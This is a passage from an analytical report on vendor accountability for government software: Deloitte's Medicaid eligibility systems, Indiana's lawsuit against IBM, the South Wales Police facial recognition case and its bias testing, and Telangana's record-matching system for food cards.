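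Crenshaw postponed the remedy and told the parties to make two serious attempts at mediation first. He had also put off deciding whether the state could afford an injunction. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal judge in Tennessee sides with individuals terminated from Medicaid* (2024) suggested retroactive reinstatement, which could cover medical bills from the months people went without insurance.

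The state has not had to appeal. In September 2024 it obtained, without opposition, Crenshaw's (2024) *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment*, clarifying that the liability ruling was not final and that the time for appeals had not begun. In 2026 the *Litigation* page of the Tennessee Justice Center, which also represents the plaintiffs, still described the case as ongoing, with appeals possible. By late 2026, more than seven years after Davis lost her coverage, no remedy order or appeal had become public.

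### Defects, change requests and the bill

Deloitte distinguishes defects, which it says it repairs without charge, from change requests, which the state pays for. TennCare's spokesperson, Amy Lawrence, told KFF Health News that the state does not pay to fix vendor errors. But a 2023 amendment raised the cap on what Deloitte could earn from changes outside the original scope to $417 million, from $103.6 million four years earlier. Lawrence attributed the increase to modernisation and new federal requirements during the pandemic. The caps do not show how much Deloitte was paid, or how much of the extra work, if any, corrected mistakes.

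Who pays therefore depends on what counts as a defect. If the specification says that a new mother keeps coverage for twelve months and the software stops it after two, the vendor has made an error. If the agency and the vendor both overlooked a group of people when writing the specification, the software still matches it. Adding the missing rule then looks like new work, and the public pays for it even though the vendor shared the oversight.

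Florida shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a defect. A state employee testified in 2024 that the system had gone back to giving new mothers two months of coverage when they were entitled to twelve. Harikumar Kallumkal, a Deloitte managing director, testified that this was not a defect, although Deloitte had fixed it for free. He then said that a separate defect, which kept some historical data from loading, might have caused mothers to lose coverage, but he did not know how many.

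Kentucky paid to fix a fault in its Deloitte-run benefits system. Beverly Likens lost her Medicaid in June 2023, partly because the fault blocked her new application. A lawyer soon got her reinstated, but the state took ten months to put in the first part of the fix. It called the problem a "limitation of the system" and not a technical issue. The change cost $522,455 for more than 3,500 hours of work, or just under $150 an hour.

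The federal government probably bore most of that cost, because it pays 90% of what states spend on developing Medicaid eligibility systems and 75% of what they spend on running them. Kentucky's share would have been about $52,000 at the development rate or $131,000 at the operating rate. This arrangement helps poorer states buy better systems, but it also gives states less reason to dispute an invoice.

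Agencies also limit the hours available for corrections. Florida set aside 12,600 hours a year for Deloitte's revisions. After advocates sued over confusing termination notices, the state asked Deloitte how long it would take to change them, and Deloitte estimated 28,000 hours. Deloitte later proposed a narrower revision that would take 12,000. Kallumkal agreed under cross-examination that more hours meant more revenue for Deloitte.

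Colorado's auditors found errors in 67% of the notices they sampled in 2020. After what the state's Medicaid chief called "heated" negotiations, Deloitte credited the state with $5 million towards further work. A 2023 audit still found problems in 90% of the notices sampled. Colorado has since said that it has rewritten most of the notices and that its contract now has procedures for problems the contractor causes. After the Colorado credit, Deloitte also refunded part of a fee in Australia over a report with AI errors.

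KFF Health News reviewed contracts and court records from many states, but its reports do not describe any accuracy test that Deloitte had to pass before TEDS went live. TennCare could have run a simple test by moving the files of people already in each disability category into TEDS and checking whether they stayed covered. Hill's and Vaughn's files went into TEDS four months before the statewide launch, so there was probably time to catch the error.

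### "They're not Deloitte systems"

Kenneth Smith, who leads Deloitte's national human services division, says that the states own these systems, direct their operation and make the policies. "They're not Deloitte systems," he told KFF Health News. The Tennessee ruling partly supports him, because it found that Hagan had the final say over the design of TEDS and still decides on updates. But an official can approve a design without understanding it. Matt Salo, a former head of the national association of state Medicaid directors, said that the contractors hold the expertise and are "running circles around the state capacity".

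Smith also argues that each system is custom-made, so a change in one state probably has nothing to do with another. That is harder to accept for Tennessee, whose system contains parts of Georgia's. It is also hard to reconcile with Deloitte's bid for work in Michigan, in which the firm said the state would benefit from experience in 31 others, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (July 2026).

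NPR describes errors in Michigan and Texas that resemble Tennessee's. Michigan's system failed to register that Marie Noon was disabled, applied the wrong income formula and refused her coverage. She paid for her own medicines until the state reversed the decision months later. Deloitte replied that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities". Disability categories are complicated everywhere, and three separate teams could get them wrong, so the similarity doesn't prove that the states share faulty code. But a vendor that works in 25 states is well placed to know which categories tend to cause errors, and could test for those errors in the next state.

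In January 2024, the National Health Law Program filed a complaint about repeated errors with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accusing Deloitte of unfair and deceptive trade practices. Smith called the complaint "without merit", and the commission confirmed only that it had received it.

In October 2025 four senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors. They asked whether the companies face penalties when their systems wrongly end someone's coverage, and whether any contract rewards them for removing people, according to WUSF's *Senators press Deloitte, other contractors on errors in Medicaid eligibility systems* (2025). Neither the complaint nor the letters are known to have led to a general change in vendors' terms. But vendors have more to do, because a 2025 federal law requires many Medicaid recipients to prove that they work, and states are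 hurrying to adapt their systems by 2027. California expects to make the changes through its existing change-order process. Deloitte's Tennessee contract, worth $823 million in 2024, had reached $1.12 billion over a decade by July 2026.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana took its vendor to court, which Tennessee has not done. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the state's welfare system the worst in America, and on 27 December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and a group of partner companies to modernise it. According to Justice David (2016), writing for the Indiana Supreme Court in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, people would apply online or through call centres, staff would work from electronic documents, and decisions would move from county offices to a central operation. The ruling describes no machine learning,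 and much of the trouble came from queues, lost paperwork and staff turnover.

Problems appeared at once in the first twelve counties, but Indiana approved expansion, eventually to 59 of its 92 counties. A recession more than doubled unemployment, floods hit in 2008, and the state added to IBM's work eleven times. In March 2009 it sent IBM a list of 36 problems. Soon after the two sides agreed on a plan to correct them, federal officials reported complaints of long waits, wrongful removals and denials without proper notice of the right to appeal. The state ended the contract that October. In May 2010 the state and IBM sued each other on the same day.

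The contract had several sets of performance measures, and IBM owed fixed payments if it missed them. "Service levels" measured the accuracy of IBM's processing, and "key performance indicators" covered other matters important to the state and its clients. The contract also set payments for missed rollout milestones and federal penalties. But the service levels applied only once the new system was running in every county, which never happened. The payments for inaccuracy therefore did not apply during the rollout, when mistakes were perhaps most likely.

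The targets that IBM was found to have consistently missed were for timeliness. Speed matters to someone waiting for food assistance, but a wrong refusal sent within the deadline would still have counted as on time.

### Was the breach material?

Indiana could end the contract for IBM's failures only if the breach was "material", meaning serious enough in view of the whole agreement. The trial judge, David Dreyer, thought it was not. In his view, IBM had made up for its late work by paying the fixed sums in the contract. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he wrote in his 2012 ruling, blaming both misguided government policy and corporate ambition (Law360, 2012). He rejected the state's claim and awarded IBM $12 million on top of $40 million that the state already owed it.

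The Court of Appeals reversed him in 2014. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*, the court held that the contract's central purpose was to serve poor people lawfully, under federal rules, and that IBM had failed to do so after 36 months and $437 million. IBM objected that the court had relied on the contract's policy objectives, such as accurate and timely decisions, even though these did not add to IBM's obligations under the contract's terms.

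The Indiana Supreme Court accepted the objection in 2016 but still ruled against IBM. David reasoned that if a contract defines material breach, courts should use that definition. This contract allowed the state to add up smaller breaches, and it listed eight criteria for judging IBM's work, including the state's reasonable satisfaction and IBM's efforts to help achieve the policy objectives. The court could therefore still consider the objectives as part of a measure IBM had agreed to.

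The fixed payments did not help IBM's case either, because the contract preserved the state's right to terminate. The recession and floods did not help because IBM could have asked for a change to the contract or given formal notice that the floods prevented its work, but did neither.

IBM's best evidence was perhaps the state's own praise. In December 2008 Daniels had called the new system "far better than what preceded it", and a senior official had given IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten. David answered that the public comments mostly compared the system with the old one, and that the state was dissatisfied by 2009, as IBM's executives admitted. Tennessee would face the same difficulty if it sued Deloitte. TennCare has called TEDS "a transformative tool" and defended it in court for years, and Deloitte's lawyers would surely cite both.

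### What Indiana recovered, and for whom

The case went back to the trial court to calculate damages. In August 2017 Judge Heather Welch awarded the state $128 million, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *State of Indiana Awarded $128 Million in IBM Case* (2017), a notice from the state's lawyers. Indiana still owed IBM about $50 million for unpaid fees and equipment, so its net gain before interest was about $78 million, less than a fifth of the $437 million. In June 2019, nearly ten years after the state ended the contract, the state Supreme Court upheld $125 million in direct damages and allowed IBM interest on its share from March 2018, as Indiana Courts (2019) reported. One justice dissented in part.

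People who had been refused benefits sued the head of the state agency in a separate class action, *Perdue v. Gargano*. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the agency's denial notices explained too little to satisfy due process. It also held that the agency could refuse applicants who failed to cooperate in establishing their eligibility. As in Tennessee, the state had to answer for the notices, whatever its vendor had contributed.

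In a contract claim a state can recover its own losses, such as the extra cost of repairing or replacing the system, federal penalties and perhaps settlements with the public. Those losses do not normally include a benefit claimant's unpaid medical bills or missed operation. A wrongful refusal may even save the state money, because the state pays that person nothing unless it is later forced to. Benefit claimants are not parties to the contract and usually have no right to share in what the state wins, so Indiana could put its damages into the general budget.

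An agency could instead write a contract that makes the vendor pay a fixed sum for each wrongful termination the vendor causes, requires the agency to pass that money to the person affected, and applies the accuracy targets from the first day of the rollout. The vendor would charge more to take on that risk, and the two sides would still have to agree on who caused each error.

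## South Wales Police: the duty to test facial recognition bought from a vendor

The American cases all began after the harm was done. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its facial recognition cameras scanned his face in public. He did not claim that the system had mistaken him for anyone, and nobody had shown that the software was biased. He still won in August 2020, partly because the force had never checked it for bias. The software, NeoFace Watch, came from the Japanese company NEC and, unlike MiDAS and TEDS, used machine learning.

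### From a face to an alert

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs that the police choose for each operation. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) describes the steps. A camera films the street, and the software finds each face and converts measurements of its features into numbers. It compares these with the numbers for every face on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether colleagues nearby should stop the person.

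A low threshold produces more false alerts, and a high one misses more people on the list. The vendor usually suggests a value, but the police can normally change it. The vendor determines how well the scores distinguish between faces, while the police decide how many mistakes to accept.

One measure of those mistakes is the false positive identification rate, the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert as they pass. Another is the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be high even when the false positive identification rate is tiny.

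Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, gives error rates for two generations of NeoFace. With a watchlist of 2,000 to 4,000 images, the older software recognised about 72% of the people on the list and gave a false alert for about 1 in 1,000 other people. If 30,000 people walked past the cameras and ten of them were on the watchlist, it would correctly flag about seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 30 others, so about four in five alerts would be wrong.

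The version that NPL tested in 2022 would flag nine of the ten. It would produce about one false alert for every two crowds of this size with a watchlist of 1,000 images, and about five per crowd with 10,000, because a larger watchlist gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone. If only one wanted person came by that day, most of the alerts from the larger watchlist would be wrong.

South Wales Police had a poor record on this second measure. Between mid-2017 and June 2018, 208 of its 290 alerts were false.

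### What Bridges won and lost

Bridges was near South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force had used the cameras about 50 times by April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of his five grounds of appeal.

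One ground of appeal concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and lets the state interfere only "in accordance with the law". The police relied on data protection legislation, a government code on surveillance cameras and their own policies. None of these clearly limited who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. The Court of Appeal called these gaps "the two critical defects" in the legal framework. One of the force's watchlist categories covered people merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

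The force's data protection impact assessment, which the Data Protection Act 2018 required, failed for the same reason. The force had written it assuming it was not infringing Article 8.

Bridges lost on proportionality because, according to the Court of Appeal's summary, the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. He also lost an argument about a policy document the 2018 Act requires, since both events took place before the Act came into force. The ruling did not ban the technology, and South Wales Police was using it in Cardiff again by August 2022.

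### Why the vendor's word was not enough

The third successful ground matters most to agencies that buy software. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. They have to consider the possible effects of a policy before they adopt it and for as long as they use it. If they lack the information to do this, they have to get it. They cannot delegate the duty, although they can presumably hire someone else to run a test.

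The High Court had thought that the force had no reason in 2017 to suspect its software. The appeal judges said this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking what they ought to find out. They also said the force could not rely on the officer who checked each alert, because people misidentify faces too and the check did not tell the force whether the software was biased.

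A constable, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed the alerts and seen no bias. About 98% of both the correct and the false alerts concerned people he classed as white north European. But only about three false alerts concerned anyone else, and whether that suggests bias depends on the makeup of the crowd. If people outside that group made up 1% of the crowd, the software was wrongly flagging them at a higher rate than white people. If they made up 10%, the rate was lower. To protect privacy, the force deleted the data on everyone who did not set off an alert, so it could never have learned from ordinary use whether the software was biased.

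That left the vendor's assurance. Paul Roberts, who ran facial recognition for NEC's British subsidiaries, said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not disclose its exact make-up, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias on that basis.

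The judges did not decide which of them was right. They noted that the force obtained Roberts's statement only after Bridges sued, and had never satisfied itself about bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". Roberts also described what went into the software, which is weaker evidence than its error rates for different groups. The judges accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but said it did not enable the force to meet its own duty.

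The court did not order NEC to disclose anything, because the company was not a party to the case and the duty to test belonged to the force. If a vendor refuses to allow proper checks, the buyer has to find another way to test the product or risk using it unlawfully. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the problem as how to divide the burden of testing between the government and the person affected. Bridges had no access to NeoFace, whereas the force held a licence and could have negotiated for a test.

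The ruling requires reasonable steps to check for bias, but it does not specify what kind of test is enough or how much bias is too much. The only remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, which both sides considered sufficient.

### What the laboratory found

NPL later tested NeoFace by measuring its errors, which does not require knowing the training data. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, funded the work for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, 405 people aged 12 to 76 walked past police cameras during four operations in London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the youngest were police cadets. NPL then ran the video through NeoFace using a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. This was far longer than any police watchlist, but a shorter one would have produced too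 few errors to compare.

The system produced no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64. At 0.60, NEC's default, seven participants set off false alerts, four of them Asian, three Black and none white. Mansfield reports that this imbalance was not statistically significant, but with only seven people the test could easily have missed a real difference. At 0.56, 33 participants did, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white. This imbalance was statistically significant, as Black participants accounted for only 29% of the walks past the cameras. Men and women set off false alerts in almost equal numbers.

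The software also missed some people it should have recognised. At a threshold of 0.60, it recognised 87% of women and 90% of men. It recognised 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary, stressed that some settings produced no significant difference between groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases that settings could only mitigate. Both descriptions fit the results, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of vendor.

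### A known bias in the national database

Police also use facial recognition after a crime to compare a face from CCTV or a phone with stored photographs. Forces across the UK can search about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database with software that the Home Office bought from another vendor, Cognitec. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

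The National Physical Laboratory tested this software on much the same participants and photographs. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), its report, defines a false positive as a search that returns a candidate above the threshold when the person searched for is not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

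| Group | NeoFace: people on the watchlist recognised | NeoFace: estimated false alerts | Cognitec: searches with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 91% | under 1 in 10,000 | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 90% | 1 in 4,600 | 5.3% |
| Black women | 83% | 1 in 4,700 | 9.9% |
| Black men | 90% | 1 in 4,300 | 0.4% |
| White women | 89% | under 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| White men | 88% | under 1 in 10,000 | 0.0% |

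The NeoFace figures are for a threshold of 0.60, and the false-alert estimates assume a London watchlist of 10,000 images. The two programs score faces on different scales, so their thresholds and error rates are not directly comparable.

A false match in the database mainly puts the person in the stored photograph at risk, because they may become a suspect. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the software then found only 92% of the people who were in the database, and only 87% of the Black people who were in it.

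Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an NPL review. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The decision was reversed about a month later, after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Those figures include wrong matches, so they do not show how many correct identifications the police lost.

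The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, heard about the bias only in late November 2025, days before the Home Office published the results. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

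The Home Office responds that a trained user and an investigator check every possible match, and that police never act on the software's result alone. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake. *Bridges* suggests that the officers' checks do not discharge the equality duty. But that duty may not have required the police to keep the higher threshold, because an authority that has rigorously considered the risk of discrimination can decide how much weight to give it. A person wrongly singled out by the software might have to prove actual discrimination, which the claimant in *Bridges* never tried to do.

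### Binding duties and guidance in late 2026

Police forces must comply with the equality duty, data protection law and Article 8. They must also "have regard" to the surveillance camera code, a weaker obligation that lets them depart from the code for good reason. As of mid-November 2026, Parliament had passed no law specifically about police facial recognition.

In a second major court challenge, *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, had been stopped in London after the force's system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. Page (2026), in *The legality of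 police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the claimants framed the case narrowly, around whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough. The judges said the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, so the case added little on the duty to test.

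The government plans to go further. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises independent bias testing, a statutory code of practice and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. These are still proposals. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

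Transparency rules are weaker. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a record of what a tool does, who supplied it and how they manage its risks. The government made this compulsory for central departments in 2024 through policy, not statute, and participation is voluntary for local police forces. A published record also does not prove that anyone has tested the tool properly.

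The Procurement Act 2023 binds public buyers, including police forces, but it mainly governs how they advertise and award contracts and sets no limit on bias or error rates. The government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advised buyers to assess a system's risks early and to avoid products whose workings they could not examine. This advice was not binding, but a force can turn it into an enforceable duty by writing test access and accuracy standards into the contract.

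The government also wants a new National Police Service to buy technology centrally, partly for "more rapid deployment", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). A central buyer could pay for one good test on behalf of every force. But the Home Office bought the Cognitec software centrally, so every force got software with the same bias.

### Before use or after it

*Bridges* led to more testing, but much of it came years after police began using the technology. South Wales Police started using NeoFace in 2017, and NPL published its results in 2023. The national database had offered facial searches for about a decade before the Home Office commissioned NPL's tests.

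Essex Police already had the South Wales Police judgment to guide it when it bought a live facial recognition system from the vendor Corsight. Its equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026) lists results from a US government study that Corsight had provided during procurement as evidence for the equality duty. Kent Police (2026) listed the same results. Computer Weekly reports criticism that Essex had repeated Corsight's misleading claims about bias, and that the US standards institute held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited.

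University of Cambridge researchers then recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the Essex cameras during a live operation. The system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. These identifications were correct, so the unfairness was that Black people on the watchlist were more likely to be caught than white people on it. The force paused the cameras, updated the software and by March 2026 was preparing to resume. By then it had scanned 2.5 million people, according to Big Brother Watch.

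The Essex episode also supports the police's case for trials in live conditions, because the field test revealed a problem that the supplier's results had not. Mansfield's study supports that case too. NeoFace put the right person first in every search of still photographs, but recognised only 89% in the street. On the most crowded day the figure fell to 83%, partly because taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. In Cardiff, temperatures of 33°C disabled the cameras, and the replacement performed worse until NPL adjusted its settings. A laboratory test alone would probably have missed these problems.

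But a force can hold a live trial without stopping members of the public. NPL used participants who were not on the operational watchlists and analysed their results afterwards from recorded video. A force could do the same before its first real operation, with volunteers and no power to act on the alerts. The Court of Appeal said that the equality duty applies equally during a trial, when gathering information about bias may be even more important.

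Testing appears to be moving earlier. The Home Office says it has independently tested the live system in the vans it funds and the software that forces can start using in 2027 in place of Cognitec's. Its plans of November 2026 would require independent bias tests for any such technology, but leave open whether a force must wait for the results before using it.

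## Telangana: welfare withdrawn after a bought algorithm matched the wrong records

Officials in Telangana, a state in southern India, use software from the company Posidex Technologies to check whether people who claim subsidised food are really poor. The software compares names, addresses and other written details. In 2021 officials refused a food card to Bismillah Bee, who lives with 12 relatives in a three-room house in a Hyderabad slum, on the grounds that her husband owned a car. He was a rickshaw puller with mouth cancer, and the car belonged to a man with a similar name. The fullest account of her case is an Al Jazeera investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024).

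### How two men became one car owner

Entity resolution means finding and joining records that refer to the same person or household. It is difficult when databases share no identity number and clerks spell names and addresses differently, because a program that accepts only exact matches will miss many true ones.

Amnesty International (2024) describes three stages in how the software matches records. The software first cleans the data and groups records that look alike, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which would make about 72 quadrillion pairs. The software then scores the similarity of the remaining pairs, and a machine-learning model estimates how likely each pair is to be a match. Finally, the software clusters all the records that seem to belong to one person. Someone has to set a threshold for how similar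 two records must be to count as a match.

Bee's husband was Syed Ali, and the car's owner was Syed Hyder Ali. Neither the state nor Posidex has published the matching rules, so the scores in this example are invented. Suppose the software awards up to 40 points for the name, 40 for the address and 20 for the date of birth, and joins two records that earn at least 70% of the available points. The names share two words and earn 30 points. The addresses are in the same neighbourhood and earn another 30. The vehicle record has no date of birth, so only 80 points are available. The score is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the software joins the records. The family then becomes ineligible under a fixed rule that no household with a four-wheeled vehicle may hold a food card. If the vehicle record had included the owner's date of birth, and it differed from Syed Ali's, the score would have been 60 out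 of 100, too low to join the records, and the family would have remained eligible.

A threshold of 80% would also have avoided matching the two men, but it would have missed some real car owners whose addresses are spelled two ways. Amnesty suspects that governments lean towards catching more people because they have to justify the cost of the software. Like Indiana's refusals, a wrongful removal can save the state money.

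The rule about cars was clear, and the vehicle register may have been accurate. The mistake came from matching the two sets of records, much as in the invented case of Dana Hall, whose file included the wages of someone with the same name.

### Who built it and who decided

The system, Samagra Vedika, began in 2016 as a tool for Hyderabad's police to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The Government of India's *Data “Of the People, By the People, For the People”*, a chapter of its 2018–19 economic survey, praised the state for linking about 25 datasets, including ones on crime, property, taxes and education. The system also linked people to their relatives, which made false matches more damaging. The state issues a food card to the oldest woman in a family, so if the system wrongly attributed a car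 to her husband, the whole household could lose its rice.

The state provided the records and set the eligibility rules. Posidex supplied the matching technology, and the Pulitzer Center investigation credits the company with developing all of Samagra Vedika. According to Amnesty International, the system is based on EntityMatch, a general-purpose Posidex product. Posidex also markets EntityMatch to businesses to check new customers' details against identity documents. A customer opening an account can usually explain a mismatch on the spot, but Telangana cancelled cards without notice, so many families had no such chance. It is unclear whether the state or Posidex chose the matching threshold.

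State officials made the final decision, but they had to check the system's result first and give reasons and evidence if they departed from it. As in Michigan, disagreeing with the software took more work than agreeing. Officials were still supposed to verify claims in person, but Bee said nobody had visited her home. A journalist on the investigation says in The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* that officials in several states simply rejected anyone the software identified as rich, on the grounds that "people lie and hide their wealth".

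Telangana cancelled cards under directives the central government issued in 2016, but the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution has since told parliament that the states are responsible for identifying ineligible households.

Bee had lost her original card in 2016, and the car record does not explain why. Officials rejected her new application after more than four years. With help from ASEEM, a Hyderabad charity, she obtained the car's registration number and traced its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but then said that her family earned too much, a claim the investigation disputes. The card had entitled the family to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees.

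### The Supreme Court's order

SQ Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, went to court over 1.9 million cards that the state had cancelled without a hearing. Telangana's High Court dismissed the case in March 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended. In the Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), two judges called that decision "cryptic" and ordered the state to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under the 2016 directives. They also told the state's chief secretary, its top civil servant, to report what field checks, if any, officials had made before the cancellations. *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges reminded the state it was dealing with people who depended on rations and that this was "not a luxury litigation".

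The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports that Masood's lawyer argued a computer algorithm had led to the cancellations, partly because Aadhaar numbers, India's biometric identity numbers, were entered wrongly. But the judges mentioned neither an algorithm nor Posidex in their order. As usual in public law, the families did not have to show who had caused the errors, but the state could keep using the software without explaining how it worked.

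### What each number counts

Nobody has published a count of the families that lost food because of a false match. The 1.9 million in the court's order is the number of cards cancelled for any reason. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary* puts that number at nearly 2.2 million. The Pulitzer Center investigation reports 1.86 million cards cancelled and 142,086 new applications rejected between 2014 and 2019, a period that began two years before Samagra Vedika existed.

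After the order, the state received 491,899 applications for rechecking. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The investigation concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but the figures do not support "at least", because they cover only the processed applications. The error rate among all the cancelled cards could be lower, since people who were sure they qualified may have been more likely to apply. It could also be higher, since some eligible families had probably moved, died or given up, and officials could wrongly refuse people a second time, as they apparently did with Bee. Some families approved in 2022 may have been too well off to qualify in 2016. The approvals also do not show how many of the original mistakes came from the software.

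The quality of the rechecks is also uncertain. *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*, a report on the news site Siasat.com, describes a plan to recheck about 163,000 cards in the city in 15 days. That pace, nearly 11,000 a day, would have left little time for home visits, although the official in charge expected rain to delay the work. She said officials had rejected people for having cars or paying a lot of property tax, and both reasons depend on matching the right records.

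Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of Telangana's information technology department, has given more favourable figures. HuffPost India (2020) quotes him saying in a 2019 speech that he could produce a person's entire digital footprint from their name "at about 96% accuracy". In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), he said the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. The government has said the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors.

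The 95% figure covers only people who should have been refused. Suppose 1,000 families apply and 100 are ineligible. Software that stops 95 of those 100 meets Ranjan's standard whether it also stops five or 300 of the 900 eligible families. The government's 5% figure is closer to what a claimant needs to know, but it is unclear what counts as a case. As with the police cameras in Wales, many of the matches could be wrong even if the error rate across everyone checked is low.

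Telangana officials could have visited 1,000 households chosen at random from the cancelled cards and, at little cost, estimated the share who were still eligible to within about three percentage points. In Haryana, a northern state with its own family database, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through the database, or about 70%, were eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective. The database had listed many living people as dead, and in 2022 a 102-year-old man held a mock wedding procession to prove that he was alive. Haryana's errors were of a different kind, so its rate cannot be used to estimate Telangana's.

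### Asking for the code

The journalists asked the state for Samagra Vedika's source code and data formats under India's Right to Information Act. The information technology department refused, saying that the company had "rights over" them. NEC had likewise cited commercial secrecy in the South Wales case. The Indian law exempts trade secrets, but officials must release the information if they are satisfied that a larger public interest justifies it. Amnesty International points out that the department never considered whether the public interest justified release.

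After repeated requests and appeals, an official offered one of the journalists a demonstration, which turned out to be a fast slide show that she could not record or copy. The team found some bidding records, but neither the state nor Posidex has published data that would let outsiders check the claimed accuracy. The contract terms, including any warranty or liability cap, do not appear to be public either. The department that issues food cards referred Masood to the information technology department, and when he asked Posidex about accuracy, he did not get a satisfactory answer.

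Posidex declined the journalists' interview requests and did not reply to Amnesty. Its website says the system can save a state "a few hundred crores" of rupees (several billion) a year.

Ranjan told the investigation that the old system of personal checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is a serious concern, since India's food programme has a long history of officials diverting supplies. He also said that the state had bought the software through an open tender, and that departments had tested it on samples in various places and found "very high levels of accuracy". The state has not published those results, which would be its best answer to the critics. Ranjan told South First that the investigation had found only "a single case" of a genuine applicant being excluded, but the reporters had confirmed three of about ten cases in Masood's petition, and the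 state's own recheck had approved more than 15,000 applications.

### Testing from outside

Amnesty spent 2023 trying to test the system without the state's help. It could not get into Samagra Vedika, so it planned to buy access to EntityMatch and run invented records through the software. The researchers would know which records belonged to the same person, so they could count the false matches and check whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Journalists and independent researchers had already used information requests to find out how the state organised its data, which helped Amnesty design realistic records. The audit never took place because the software cost too much.

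Even a completed audit would have left large gaps. The version on sale differed from the state's, which may have used a different threshold and compared different details. Tests on invented records also cannot show how many blanks and misspellings the real databases contain, or what officials do after a match. According to Amnesty, outside audits have almost always succeeded only where the public agency had developed or owned the software. It therefore wants governments to give independent auditors free access. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) quotes Amnesty researcher David Nolan as saying that a "regulatory vacuum" makes such investigations extremely hard.

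### New cards and an old system

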